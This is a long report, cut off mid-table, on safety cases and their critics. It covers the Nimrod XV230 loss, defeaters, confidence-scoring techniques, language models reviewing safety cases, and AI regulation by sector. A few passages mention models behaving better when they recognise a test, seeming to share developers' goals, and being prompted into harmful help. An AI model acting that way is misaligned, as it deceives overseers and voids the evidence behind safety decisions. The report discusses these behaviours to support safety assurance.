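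There are good reasons to argue from inability. If nobody can get a model to help make a biological weapon, it will not do so in any use. Limits on the intended use offer little protection, since a person who wants a weapon will ignore them. Habli and colleagues add that many researchers expect tests during development to reveal early warning signs more effectively than later tests.

An argument from inability works only while the model lacks the dangerous capability. Once a new version has it, the old evidence no longer supports the argument, and the developer needs an argument about control instead. A model's refusal to help is much weaker evidence of safety than an inability to help. When the US AI Safety Institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, it found that specially designed prompts could get the model to assist with harmful requests.

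*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that the literature on safety cases for frontier models has borrowed the concept from other industries but neglected much of the practice behind it. If so, the long record of safety cases in those industries is no reason to expect them to work for frontier models.

Their main objection is that a safety argument should cover development as well as deployment. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and tests such as bird strikes are one part of the evidence. Clymer and colleagues say that they "specifically focus on deployment decisions", so a developer following their approach could test a finished model, find nothing wrong and release it without explaining how it chose the training data or why it trained the model as it did. This is a strong objection, because testing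 alone can't support claims about rare failures.

**Hazard analysis.** Clymer and colleagues limit their analysis to catastrophes, which they define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much damage. In conventional safety engineering, the size of the harm affects only the hazard's severity grade. A focus on catastrophes also leaves out harms such as the worsening of a user's mental state by a flattering chatbot.

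In one CAE template, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting them. It is fair to criticize this in CAE, though the SACE patterns also attach some reports directly to goals, as GSN permits. The larger problem is that no set of tests can establish that a system poses "no risk".

Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate phases, such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions in one phase affect the others. But BIG, which Habli helped write, consists of separate modules. Dividing a case seems harmless as long as somebody is responsible for the connections between the parts.

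Work on safety cases for frontier AI has a narrower aim than its critics would like. Clymer and colleagues designed their framework to support decisions about release, though they say it could be adapted to decisions about further training. Buhl and colleagues, in another founding paper, acknowledge that there is little clarity about what a safety case for a frontier model would look like. The critics accept that the frontier researchers' testing methods are rigorous. The older safety-case tradition is also open to question, as Habli and colleagues report a lack of robust evidence that safety cases are effective.

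Feakins and colleagues give an example of the kind of safety argument they would prefer. Its top goal is to show that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It examines two hazardous events, in which the model either helps somebody make a weapon of mass destruction or only appears to share its developers' goals. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. For weapons, developers cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so they train the model to refuse and add further safeguards. They document the remaining risk, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it.

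The example does not settle how much risk to accept. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, and suggest that the ALARP principle can help. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost of reducing the risk is grossly disproportionate, and the developer could never stop reducing it. Somebody would have to set a limit on the probability of catastrophe instead.

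A safety argument can combine the two schools by dividing the work according to who has the knowledge. Habli and colleagues compare a dangerous capability to a common cause failure, because it can affect every system built on the same model. The model's developer is best placed to argue about such capabilities, while the company that builds a product knows its users, hazards and surroundings. BIG includes both arguments and links them.

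The link matters because evidence on one side can depend on a claim on the other. Suppose a carmaker builds a driving assistant on a general-purpose model and shows in 3,000 tests that it refuses dangerous instructions. If the model can recognise a test and behave better during it, those results do not show what the assistant will do on the road. The carmaker probably cannot rule this out by itself, so its safety case has to state the assumption that the model does not do this and refer to the developer's evidence. The developer cannot know that an order to overtake is dangerous on a particular road, so it has to leave that hazard to the carmaker.

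## Testing whether a safety case deserves belief

A clear diagram makes a safety argument easier to question, but somebody still has to question it. Hardly anyone questioned the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, run back along the fuselage into a bay and ignited on a hot-air pipe.

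### The Nimrod safety case

The aircraft's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review that the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes. Its purpose was to find dangers of exactly this kind. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists what it got wrong about the bay where the fire started:

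| The safety case | The aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system detects and suppresses fires in the bay | The bay had no such system |
| The hot-air pipe is in use only while the engines start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation keeps the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside it | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the pipe had none |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | By 2006, the operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

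Anyone who maintained the aircraft could have corrected most of these errors. But Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says that no operators or engineers at the Nimrod's base helped write the safety case, and that very few knew it existed.

Three organisations could have caught the errors. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work, a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the Review's findings on each. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot-air pipe, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later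 rated the fire hazard tolerable. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

Haddon-Cave found that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, and the air force began using the aircraft much more heavily in the late 1990s, so many of those years were weak evidence of the risk in 2006.

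He still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, keep them short and give front-line staff a major role. He also wanted safety cases renamed "risk cases", so that authors would not start by assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry rejected the new name.

### Leveson's objection

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, whose work led to the hazard analysis method STPA, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She thinks having to make such an argument misleads people, because confirmation bias will tend to make them look for evidence that supports it and overlook evidence that doesn't. She would rather have engineers look for the ways in which a system is unsafe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) points out that her criticisms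 echo the problems Haddon-Cave found.

The Nimrod case only partly supports her objection. The belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" is a clear example of confirmation bias, but QinetiQ's approval of reports it had not read is a simpler failure that would defeat any method of assurance.

In the mailing-list message *NYTimes*, Leveson (2014) argues that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because engineers follow it and do not select what to show a regulator. This seems too strong, because engineers following a required process still have to choose severity grades, test scenarios and thresholds. For example, SMIRK's team followed the prescribed stages of AMLAS, but its testers loosened the limit on repeated misses.

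Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* singles out this statement as bold. The comparison cannot show that safety cases do harm, since offshore oil production is dangerous work and Britain required safety cases for it because of the Piper Alpha disaster. A fair comparison would need similar platforms with and without safety cases.

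Supporters of safety cases take confirmation bias seriously. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call it a credible criticism, but reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of such bias. If so, the practical answer is to make searching for counter-evidence part of the work on a safety case.

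### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of an argument. It can target a claim by describing a situation in which the claim is false, or target evidence by giving a reason to distrust it. It can also target an inference, by explaining how the evidence could be right and the claim still wrong. Reviewers can use defeaters as follows:

1. Take one claim, piece of evidence or inference, and complete the sentence "This could be wrong because...".
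2. Attach the answer to that element of the diagram. The "dialectic" extension of GSN has a special link for challenges, and a cross marks any element that a challenge has defeated.
3. Investigate. If the defeater is mistaken, record the evidence against it. If it is right, change the system, narrow the claim or find better evidence.
4. If some doubt remains, work out what would happen if it were justified. A named person then decides whether to accept it as a residual doubt.

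Bloomfield and Rushby make the search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety case, central to Assurance 2.0, their revision of the claims-arguments-evidence approach. They treat a defeater as a claim that needs its own support, so safety case authors can challenge it with another defeater, and both stay on record for later reviewers. Authors may stop searching when they are confident that no credible new information would change the decision.

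Assurance 2.0 also involves judging how well the evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. SMIRK scored 25 out of 25 in the main system tests. A system that brakes for 99% of pedestrians would match that score 78% of the time, and one that brakes for only 95% would match it 28% of the time. The score is less than three times as likely for the better system, so it is weak evidence for distinguishing the two.

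Here are three defeaters for the argument that SMIRK is acceptably safe:

| Target | Defeater | Best available answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: SMIRK rarely fails to brake for a pedestrian | It misses the road worker in 8% to 9% of images within 50 metres | None | The team must change SMIRK or the claim |
| Evidence: false positives in only 0.015% of images | The verification images contain no cones, which the detector had often mistaken for people | The internal test images contained cones, and the rate was 0.012% | The defeater fails, provided that the team did not tune the check on those images |
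| Inference: few misses in single images mean that the car will brake | Misses come in runs | SMIRK began braking for all 25 pedestrians | Some doubt remains |

The team could answer the first defeater by narrowing the claim to pedestrians in ordinary clothes, but drivers cannot avoid every road with a road worker on it, so retraining would be better. The new test would need different figures in work clothes, because the developers now know about this one.

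For the third, even if the scenarios are representative, 25 successes show only that SMIRK fails to start braking for fewer than about 11% of pedestrians, at 95% confidence. The team could run 3,000 varied scenarios in the simulator, and if SMIRK passed them all, that limit would fall to 0.1%. The team would still not know whether the simulator resembles a real road. That remaining doubt is acceptable for a demonstrator used only in simulation, but not for a system installed in a car.

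In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) observe that published examples of defeaters are sometimes ordinary failure conditions, such as a loss of power, and ask what searching for defeaters adds to a conventional safety analysis. It probably adds little when reviewers only list more hazards, but it adds more when they question the argument's evidence and inferences, since a hazard analyst would not normally ask whether a percentage of images supports a claim about braking.

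The method also depends on who takes part. "There is no fire suppression in that bay" would have been a decisive defeater for the Nimrod safety case, but only somebody who knew the aircraft could have raised it.

### Putting a number on confidence

Several researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence the whole argument deserves, because a manager can't tell this from a list of resolved and unresolved defeaters. Assessors score each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the scores up the diagram to produce a figure for the top claim.

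Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such techniques for NASA. They tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then changed the example to see whether the result still made sense. They found implausible results for nine techniques. Two of the other three had no example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for the purpose.

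One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples concerns a system with 21 hazards. Assessors score each piece of evidence by how far it is sufficient, insufficient or uncertain. Formal verification covers the first 20 hazards, with a sufficiency of 0.8 each. Graydon and Holloway then suppose the verification for hazard 20 goes badly, and lower its sufficiency to 0.05. Finally, they count the first 19 hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence.

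| Argument | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, original evidence | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| 21 hazards, bad result for hazard 20 | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| The same, with the first 19 hazards counted as one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

The technique accepts the second argument, because sufficiency is far above uncertainty, and rejects the third. Both verdicts are hard to defend. An engineer who saw the bad result for hazard 20 would investigate before anyone used the system, because one uncontrolled hazard can kill. And how analysts group hazards in a table does not change how dangerous the system is.

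Averaging the scores for each hazard can hide bad evidence behind good. Twenty hazards at 0.8 and one at 0.05 average 0.76, but if analysts merge 19 of the good ones into a single hazard at 0.8, the average falls to 0.55. Multiplying the scores creates the opposite problem. Twenty-one hazards at 0.8 each would give 0.009, so a team that divided its hazards more finely would appear to have a much worse argument.

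Graydon and Holloway found a different fault in another technique. When they cut the confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90% to 86%. A third technique includes a questionnaire item on whether there is information about the competence of the people who compiled the hazard log. Engineers with a long record of incompetence could score very well, because that record counts as information about their competence.

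The evidence for the techniques was slight. For one, 31 Master's students assessed sample arguments, and the technique's calculated results differed from a student's judgement by about as much as a student's second assessment differed from the first. The researchers used the same data to set up the technique and to test it. For another, 21 safety experts watched a presentation, after which 13 agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral.

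Graydon and Holloway want supporters of a technique to show that different assessors get similar results, that harmless changes to an argument do not alter the verdict, and that low confidence goes with more accidents. They do not say that the underlying probability theory is wrong, and a technique that gives odd results in extreme cases might still beat unaided judgement on average.

Assurance 2.0 gives numbers a smaller role. Assessors first decide whether the argument is logically sound and deal with its defeaters, and only then use probabilities to judge its strength. In the counterexample, they would have to resolve the bad result for hazard 20 before calculating anything. Subjective logic, which Herd and Burton use to adjust test results to account for doubtful data, is also better justified for a single requirement than for combining scores across a whole safety case.

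### Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is very little direct evidence on whether safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, call the evidence base poor. The main study they discuss is a 2017 review for NASA by Rinehart and colleagues, which relied entirely on existing literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. The literature contained very little systematic research. Rinehart and colleagues extracted seven claims about the benefits of safety cases, such as better organised information and more efficient certification, but none of the claims is directly about reducing accidents.

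*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and safety researchers. They found safety cases useful for communication between disciplines, but reported a lack of good tools and experienced staff. Nine interviews can reveal problems worth studying, but they cannot show how common those problems are or whether safety cases make anyone safer.

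Experiments have addressed narrower questions. Hobbs tested whether the choice of notation influences how people structure an argument, and the experiment with 31 students concerned a scoring technique. Habli and colleagues regard reports on large projects that used safety cases successfully as little more than detailed anecdotes.

A trial that counted accidents would be very hard to run. Suppose that similar products have one serious accident per 1,000 years of operation, and that safety cases halve that rate. A trial would need about 49,000 years of operation with safety cases and another 49,000 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Companies also keep most safety cases confidential, and few would pay to assure the same system twice.

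Habli and colleagues suggest comparing rival explanations of how safety cases work, including unfavourable ones. Safety cases cost money that a company could spend on other safety work, so the useful comparison is with an alternative such as a detailed prescriptive standard. Researchers could also measure something more frequent than accidents. For example, they could plant 20 errors in a safety case, give half the reviewers the structured argument and the other half the same evidence in an ordinary report, and count how many errors each half finds. This would test one way safety cases are supposed to prevent deaths, though a good result would not prove that they do.

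Habli and colleagues say that most safety activities, like safety cases, lack evidence because their effects are so hard to measure.

### Language models as authors and critics

The safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, so companies have reason to want help writing and checking it. Graydon and Lehman, who work at NASA, looked for research on using language models for this and found 14 works. Seven proposed that models write arguments or parts of them, six that models suggest defeaters, and four that models translate parts of an argument into a formal language, with some proposing more than one use.

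Only eight of the 14 included a study of how well the idea works. Some of these studies asked a model about notation, such as how many elements a goal structure has. The answers are in manuals on the internet, so a good score shows little about whether the model can assess a real argument.

Other studies checked whether a model could reproduce what people had written. In one, a model had to find defeaters for 58 statements in a safety argument about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. It fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had found, but it missed or only partly matched a substantial share. This result may overstate the model's ability, since the published examples were older than the model and could have been in its training data. It may also leave out some of what the model can do, because this kind of check doesn't count good defeaters that people missed.

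Graydon and Lehman conclude that these studies do not show that models can handle a full safety argument in any field. The studies used small examples from academic papers, whereas aircraft certification involves far more material. Models have improved greatly since then, so the old success rates are a poor guide to current ones. A fair new test would use an unpublished safety case of realistic size, containing errors the testers already know about.

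Model-written defeaters are also hard to judge. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports that two safety experts who reviewed them agreed little about their quality. The paper proposes a trained classifier to rate defeaters more objectively, and evaluates it on the collider argument and on one for adaptive cruise control. A classifier would be more consistent than the two experts, but if it learns from their ratings, it cannot be more correct than those ratings unless there is some other way to tell which defeaters are good, such as whether they led engineers to find a real flaw.

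Using a model to write safety cases could remove part of their value, even if the cases were excellent. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) notes that people may produce good cases either because of the struggle or despite it. If engineers come to understand their system by struggling to write the case, they lose that opportunity when they are given a finished draft. Graydon and Lehman likewise say that thinking is the hard part and that nobody can automate it away. Bloomfield expects that engineers, who must now justify using AI, will one day have to justify not using it.

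Language models are safer as critics of a safety case than as authors, because their mistakes do less harm. Suppose a model raises 200 defeaters and only ten are sound. If each takes ten minutes to check, reviewers spend about 33 hours and find ten real flaws. A single false statement in a model-written argument, such as a claim that a fire suppression system exists when it does not, could lead to deaths if nobody notices it. However, reviewers should not treat a short list of defeaters as evidence of safety, and a model that helped write the argument is likely to overlook the same problems when reviewing it. Graydon and Lehman also suggest giving human reviewers a checklist of common defeaters, a cheaper alternative that any study should include.

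### Who reviews the case, and who pays

A reviewer whose income depends on the developer has a reason to be lenient. The Nimrod Review shows that removing this conflict is not enough, because QinetiQ advised the ministry's team, not BAE Systems, and still approved reports it had not read. The review also quotes a railway inspector's complaint that auditors follow paper trails instead of checking what happens in practice, and seldom ask whether the safety case itself is adequate.

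Independent testing is not enough to make a safety case credible, as SMIRK's verification showed. Testers from another company can produce sound figures while nobody independently checks the conclusion drawn from them.

Lee and colleagues propose that developers build AI safety cases, a government body or accredited third party validate them, and a registry keep the approved versions so that oversight bodies can compare systems and trace changes. The proposal does not settle who pays the third party. If developers choose and pay their own validators, they can favour lenient ones. A regulator could instead appoint the validator and charge the developer a fee that does not depend on the verdict.

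Whoever pays, the client can check whether a review was thorough. Suppose two reviewers work separately, one finds 12 errors and the other finds ten, and six errors appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so that reviewer probably found about half of all the errors there are:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the two reviewers found 16 errors, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. If both lack the same knowledge, as two consultants who had never seen a Nimrod aircraft would, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. One reviewer should therefore be someone who operates or maintains the system.

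Publishing a safety case allows people the developer did not choose to review it. The Nimrod safety case was fully accessible only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site. Borg and colleagues published SMIRK's complete safety case with its detailed test results, so outsiders can find the looser limit and the missed road worker. A carmaker would have commercial reasons to publish less, but it could still release its claims, test limits and the defeaters it decided to accept.

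## What regulators require in each sector

Only a regulator or a government-authorised inspection body can keep a product off the market, and their requirements vary widely. An American carmaker can itself certify a braking system like SMIRK and start selling it, while a European aircraft maker probably cannot yet get approval for a machine-learned component whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

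### Aviation

EASA approves aircraft designs in the European Union and is still writing its rules for AI. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA expects the new rules to maintain the current level of safety. The public could comment until March 2026, but EASA had not published its responses by 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (EASA, 2026) schedules the decision for 2027.

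A second proposal will fit these general specifications into the existing rules for airworthiness, flight operations, air traffic control and other areas. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 sets of rules to amend. EASA planned to consult on this proposal during 2026 but had not done so as of September.

EASA (2026) classifies AI by how much it does without a person. Level 1 AI assists a person, for example by suggesting a route. Level 2 AI makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention. The 2025 proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2.

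Applicants would have to assess the risks before asking for approval. The proposal grades hazards from H1, where people could die, to H5, where there is no impact. It combines the grade with a likelihood to set an assurance level from AL2 to AL6, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a guide for drone operators by the 120mAGL Editorial Team. The lowest likelihood is less than one in a billion operating hours, which testing alone could not demonstrate.

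EASA would require applicants to define the operating conditions, show that their data represents those conditions, and keep records that investigators can trace. It also wants the system to explain its output well enough for a pilot or controller to know when to intervene.

EASA initially limits how critical an AI component may be, but its documents set different limits. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* quotes EASA as initially refusing learned components at the two highest design assurance levels, A and B. The 120mAGL guide lists only systems "with catastrophic failure potential" among the exclusions in EASA's later proposal. Level B covers failures that could kill a few people without destroying the aircraft, so the proposal may allow Level B components that the earlier guidance excluded.

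A certified system may not learn while it operates. Developers retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change, as EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. A new onboard computer also counts as a change. The developer must then work out which parts of the earlier evidence are still valid.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that regulators should not give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work, and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for such work. It also wants AI certified to the same standards as any other aircraft system. That would be hard, because the usual standards depend on engineers being able to trace each piece of code to a requirement. Testers of conventional software also check that their tests exercise all of the code, but Bezzecchi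 and colleagues point out that a single input can exercise every neuron in a network, so full coverage shows almost nothing. Applying the usual standards unchanged would therefore either rule out neural networks or let them pass a meaningless coverage test.

EASA can already approve individual AI projects before general rules exist by writing special conditions for them. Its AI programme manager expected that an AI system for detecting other aircraft might be approved in early 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, has drafted its own special condition, drawing on EASA's first guidance.

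The FAA also works case by case and plans to develop general standards from what it learns. One of its first examples is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced a slow conventional algorithm with a small neural network and submitted the design with its intended use and operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed in writing on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

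The function has assurance level D, the second lowest, because the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. It is also an unusually easy case because a conventional algorithm exists for the same task, so engineers can compare the network's answers with the algorithm's on as many inputs as they like. Nobody has a conventional algorithm that recognises pedestrians, so the agreement would help SMIRK's developers with the paperwork but not with the main difficulty of checking the network's answers.

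**Some guidance and standards are still in draft.** EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of its AI concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) and to symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or the lower half of Level 3 before 2035.

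The industry standard for learning assurance, ED-324, is also late. Its committee had aimed for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Three supporting documents, including one with worked examples, are due by June 2027, so applicants may have the standard for months before they have the examples.

### Road vehicles

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a government authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone sells it, and UN regulations set the tests. UN Regulation No. 152 covers emergency braking in cars. The manufacturer demonstrates the system on a test track and submits documents on how the system stays safe when something fails. SMIRK would not pass as designed, because the regulation requires a warning to the driver and SMIRK has no driver interface.

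The track tests are otherwise not very demanding, since a handful of successful runs cannot rule out even fairly common failures. The regulation also requires manufacturers to avoid needless braking, but so few runs cannot show how often it happens.

UN Regulation No. 156 requires the manufacturer to have an audited process for software updates and to check whether each update affects an approved function, as a retrained pedestrian detector would. If it does, the authority must extend the approval or issue a new one.

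**Automated driving.** UN Regulation No. 157 allows cars to drive themselves in lane on motorways, now at up to 130 km/h. Authorities test the car and audit how the manufacturer manages safety. A broader regulation, which its drafters put forward for adoption in June 2026, covers automated driving more generally. It requires the manufacturer to submit a safety case and to monitor and report on vehicles in service. Track tests are used to check the safety case and no longer have to be the only basis for approval.

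Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. An authorised company, rather than the person in the driving seat, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The Law Commissions, whose work led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case.

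The Act requires safety principles that aim for the level of "careful and competent human drivers" or better. This standard is stricter than the average-driver benchmark that Waymo uses. If average drivers injured someone twice per million miles and careful drivers once, a car with 1.5 injuries per million miles would beat the average but fall short of the British standard. To make this comparison, the regulator would first need an injury rate for careful drivers, which is as hard to obtain as one for sober drivers.

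In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA, the road safety regulator, does not approve vehicles in advance. It can investigate defects, require crash reports and order recalls. The federal standards do not require a safety case for automated driving. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would have examined participants' safety cases. States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads, and California, for example, issues permits.

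American companies can retrain and release a model without first asking a federal regulator. This lets them fix a dangerous fault within days, but it also means that only they judge whether the new version is worse in some other way.

### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most moderate- and high-risk medical devices before they go on sale. For many AI devices, manufacturers must show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI-enabled devices to describe the model, its data, its performance in different groups of patients and their plans for monitoring it.

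A significant change normally needs a new submission, which would discourage companies from correcting a model's weaknesses. Since December 2022, American law has therefore allowed a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company may later make the changes it describes without another submission. FDA guidance of December 2024 divides the plan into three parts. For the skin cancer classifier that misses too many cancers on darker skin, they might look like this:

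| Part of the plan | Content for the classifier |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain with images from more clinics to find more cancers on darker skin. The camera, the patients and the use stay the same. |
| Modification protocol | How the company will collect and label images, retrain the model, test it against fixed limits, release it and withdraw it if necessary |
| Impact assessment | What could get worse, such as missed cancers in another group or needless biopsies, and how the protocol would prevent it |

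Everything depends on the limits in the protocol. Suppose the company retrains the model and tests both versions on 1,000 images of cancers, with these invented results:

| Cancers found | Old version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin (900) | 855 (95%) | 873 (97%) |
| Darker skin (100) | 80 (80%) | 75 (75%) |
| All (1,000) | 935 (93.5%) | 948 (94.8%) |

If the protocol requires only that the overall figure not fall, the company may release the new version even though it does worse for the patients it was supposed to help. A separate limit for each group would stop the release. The plan also needs a limit on false alarms, because a model that called every mole a cancer would find all 1,000 cancers.

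With only 100 cancers on darker skin, though, a drop from 80 to 75 could easily be chance. To measure a detection rate of about 80% to within three percentage points, the company would need about 680 such images. The company should also state how many attempts it may make. If a version that is no better has a 5% chance of passing by luck, 20 independent attempts with such versions would have a 64% chance of producing at least one pass. A cap on the number of attempts would limit this problem, which would remain even if each attempt used fresh test images.

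A plan cannot cover every change. Using the classifier on photographs that patients take at home, for example, would be a new use with new hazards, so the company would have to go back to the FDA.

### Machinery and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under certain product laws. Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

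This resembles ordinary safety engineering, and the Act sets no number for acceptable risk. But the words "prior defined" could matter in practice. An assessor applying Article 9 would have good reason to reject SMIRK's result for repeated misses, because the testers used a looser limit than the written requirement.

For machinery, medical devices and some other products, the Act's requirements apply alongside existing product law, with one set of technical documents and one assessment procedure covering both. For aircraft, cars and trains, lawmakers must write the requirements into each sector's own rules, which is why EASA is drafting its proposals.

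Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, work through the first arrangement for machinery. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. For safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, it requires assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. The manufacturer can choose among three routes:

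- The notified body examines a sample of the product, and the manufacturer then makes sure that the rest match it.
- The notified body assesses the manufacturer's full quality system.
- The notified body examines the individual machine, which suits one-off products.

The first route suits a learned component well in one respect, because every copy has the same weights and one sample therefore represents the software of all the others exactly. But a retrained model is no longer the one the notified body examined.

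The AI Act also lets the notified body require further tests and demand access to the data sets and, if necessary, the model itself. The provider may have to retrain a model that does not meet the requirements.

Locherer and colleagues point out that neither law defines "self-evolving behaviour". The term could cover any trained model, or only one that keeps learning in use. On the second reading, a detector with fixed weights would not need a notified body. It might then also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk duties, since those depend on whether the product law requires outside assessment. The choice of reading could affect most learned components on sale.

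A notified body could test an AI-based detector with a standard object, such as the black cylinder that inspectors sometimes use to check that a conventional sensor detects what it should. Locherer and colleagues warn that a model could simply learn the objects in a published test. SMIRK might instead fail the cylinder test, because its developers trained the detector to distinguish cylinders from people and ignore the cylinders.

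One suggestion is that the certification authority could keep its own representative data set and hide it from developers, so that their systems could not memorise it. The set would have to be large, and the authority would have to replace it once developers had learned too much about it from repeated attempts.

Their main proposal is a safety case, which neither law mentions. They want it to have precise, measurable claims, models and assumptions that outsiders can check, rigorous reasoning, and a development process that produces reusable evidence. An assessor could then examine a single claim without retesting the whole system. They also want safety performance indicators, such as one that reopens the case when a person detector misses someone in five images in a row.

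The proposal fits the law well because the required documents already contain most of the evidence and mainly lack the reasoning that connects it. However, Locherer and colleagues compare their safety case with the legal requirements on paper and do not report that a notified body has tried it. Their example indicator also needs a hazard analysis to support it. At ten images a second, five misses take half a second, during which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second gets 80 centimetres closer to the machine. Whether that is tolerable depends on how quickly the machine stops.

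There may also be too few notified bodies with the right expertise, and smaller manufacturers could struggle with the cost of the process.

EU lawmakers have delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. According to IntuitionLabs, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A machinery maker may therefore have to comply with the Machinery Regulation for about 18 months before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin.

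A version of the amendment that the Council of the EU published in May 2026 also lets the Commission limit those duties where a product law already gives equivalent protection. Locherer and colleagues describe the Act as it stood before the amendment, so the combined procedure may differ from the one they describe.

### Nuclear power, rail and defence

The nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States published joint principles for AI in September 2024. The regulators ask operators to consider what would happen if the AI failed and how much it does without human involvement. The principles are advisory, and each regulator keeps its own licensing process.

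European railways must use a common method to assess any significant change that affects safety. They can follow an accepted code of practice, compare the change with a similar system already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. The first two options will rarely help with a new machine-learning component, so railways will usually have to estimate the risk explicitly, which is the hardest option to support. An independent body then checks the assessment.

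The AI Act does not apply to AI exclusively for military use. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI in November 2024. A US directive of January 2023 requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and calls for new testing after changes.

### One detector in three sectors

Suppose three European companies want to use SMIRK's detector. One puts it in a car whose driver remains responsible. Another puts it in a driverless factory truck that must stop for people. The third puts it in an airliner to warn the pilots of people ahead during taxiing. The table assumes that EASA adopts its proposal and that a detector with fixed weights counts as self-evolving.

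| | Car | Factory truck | Taxiing airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
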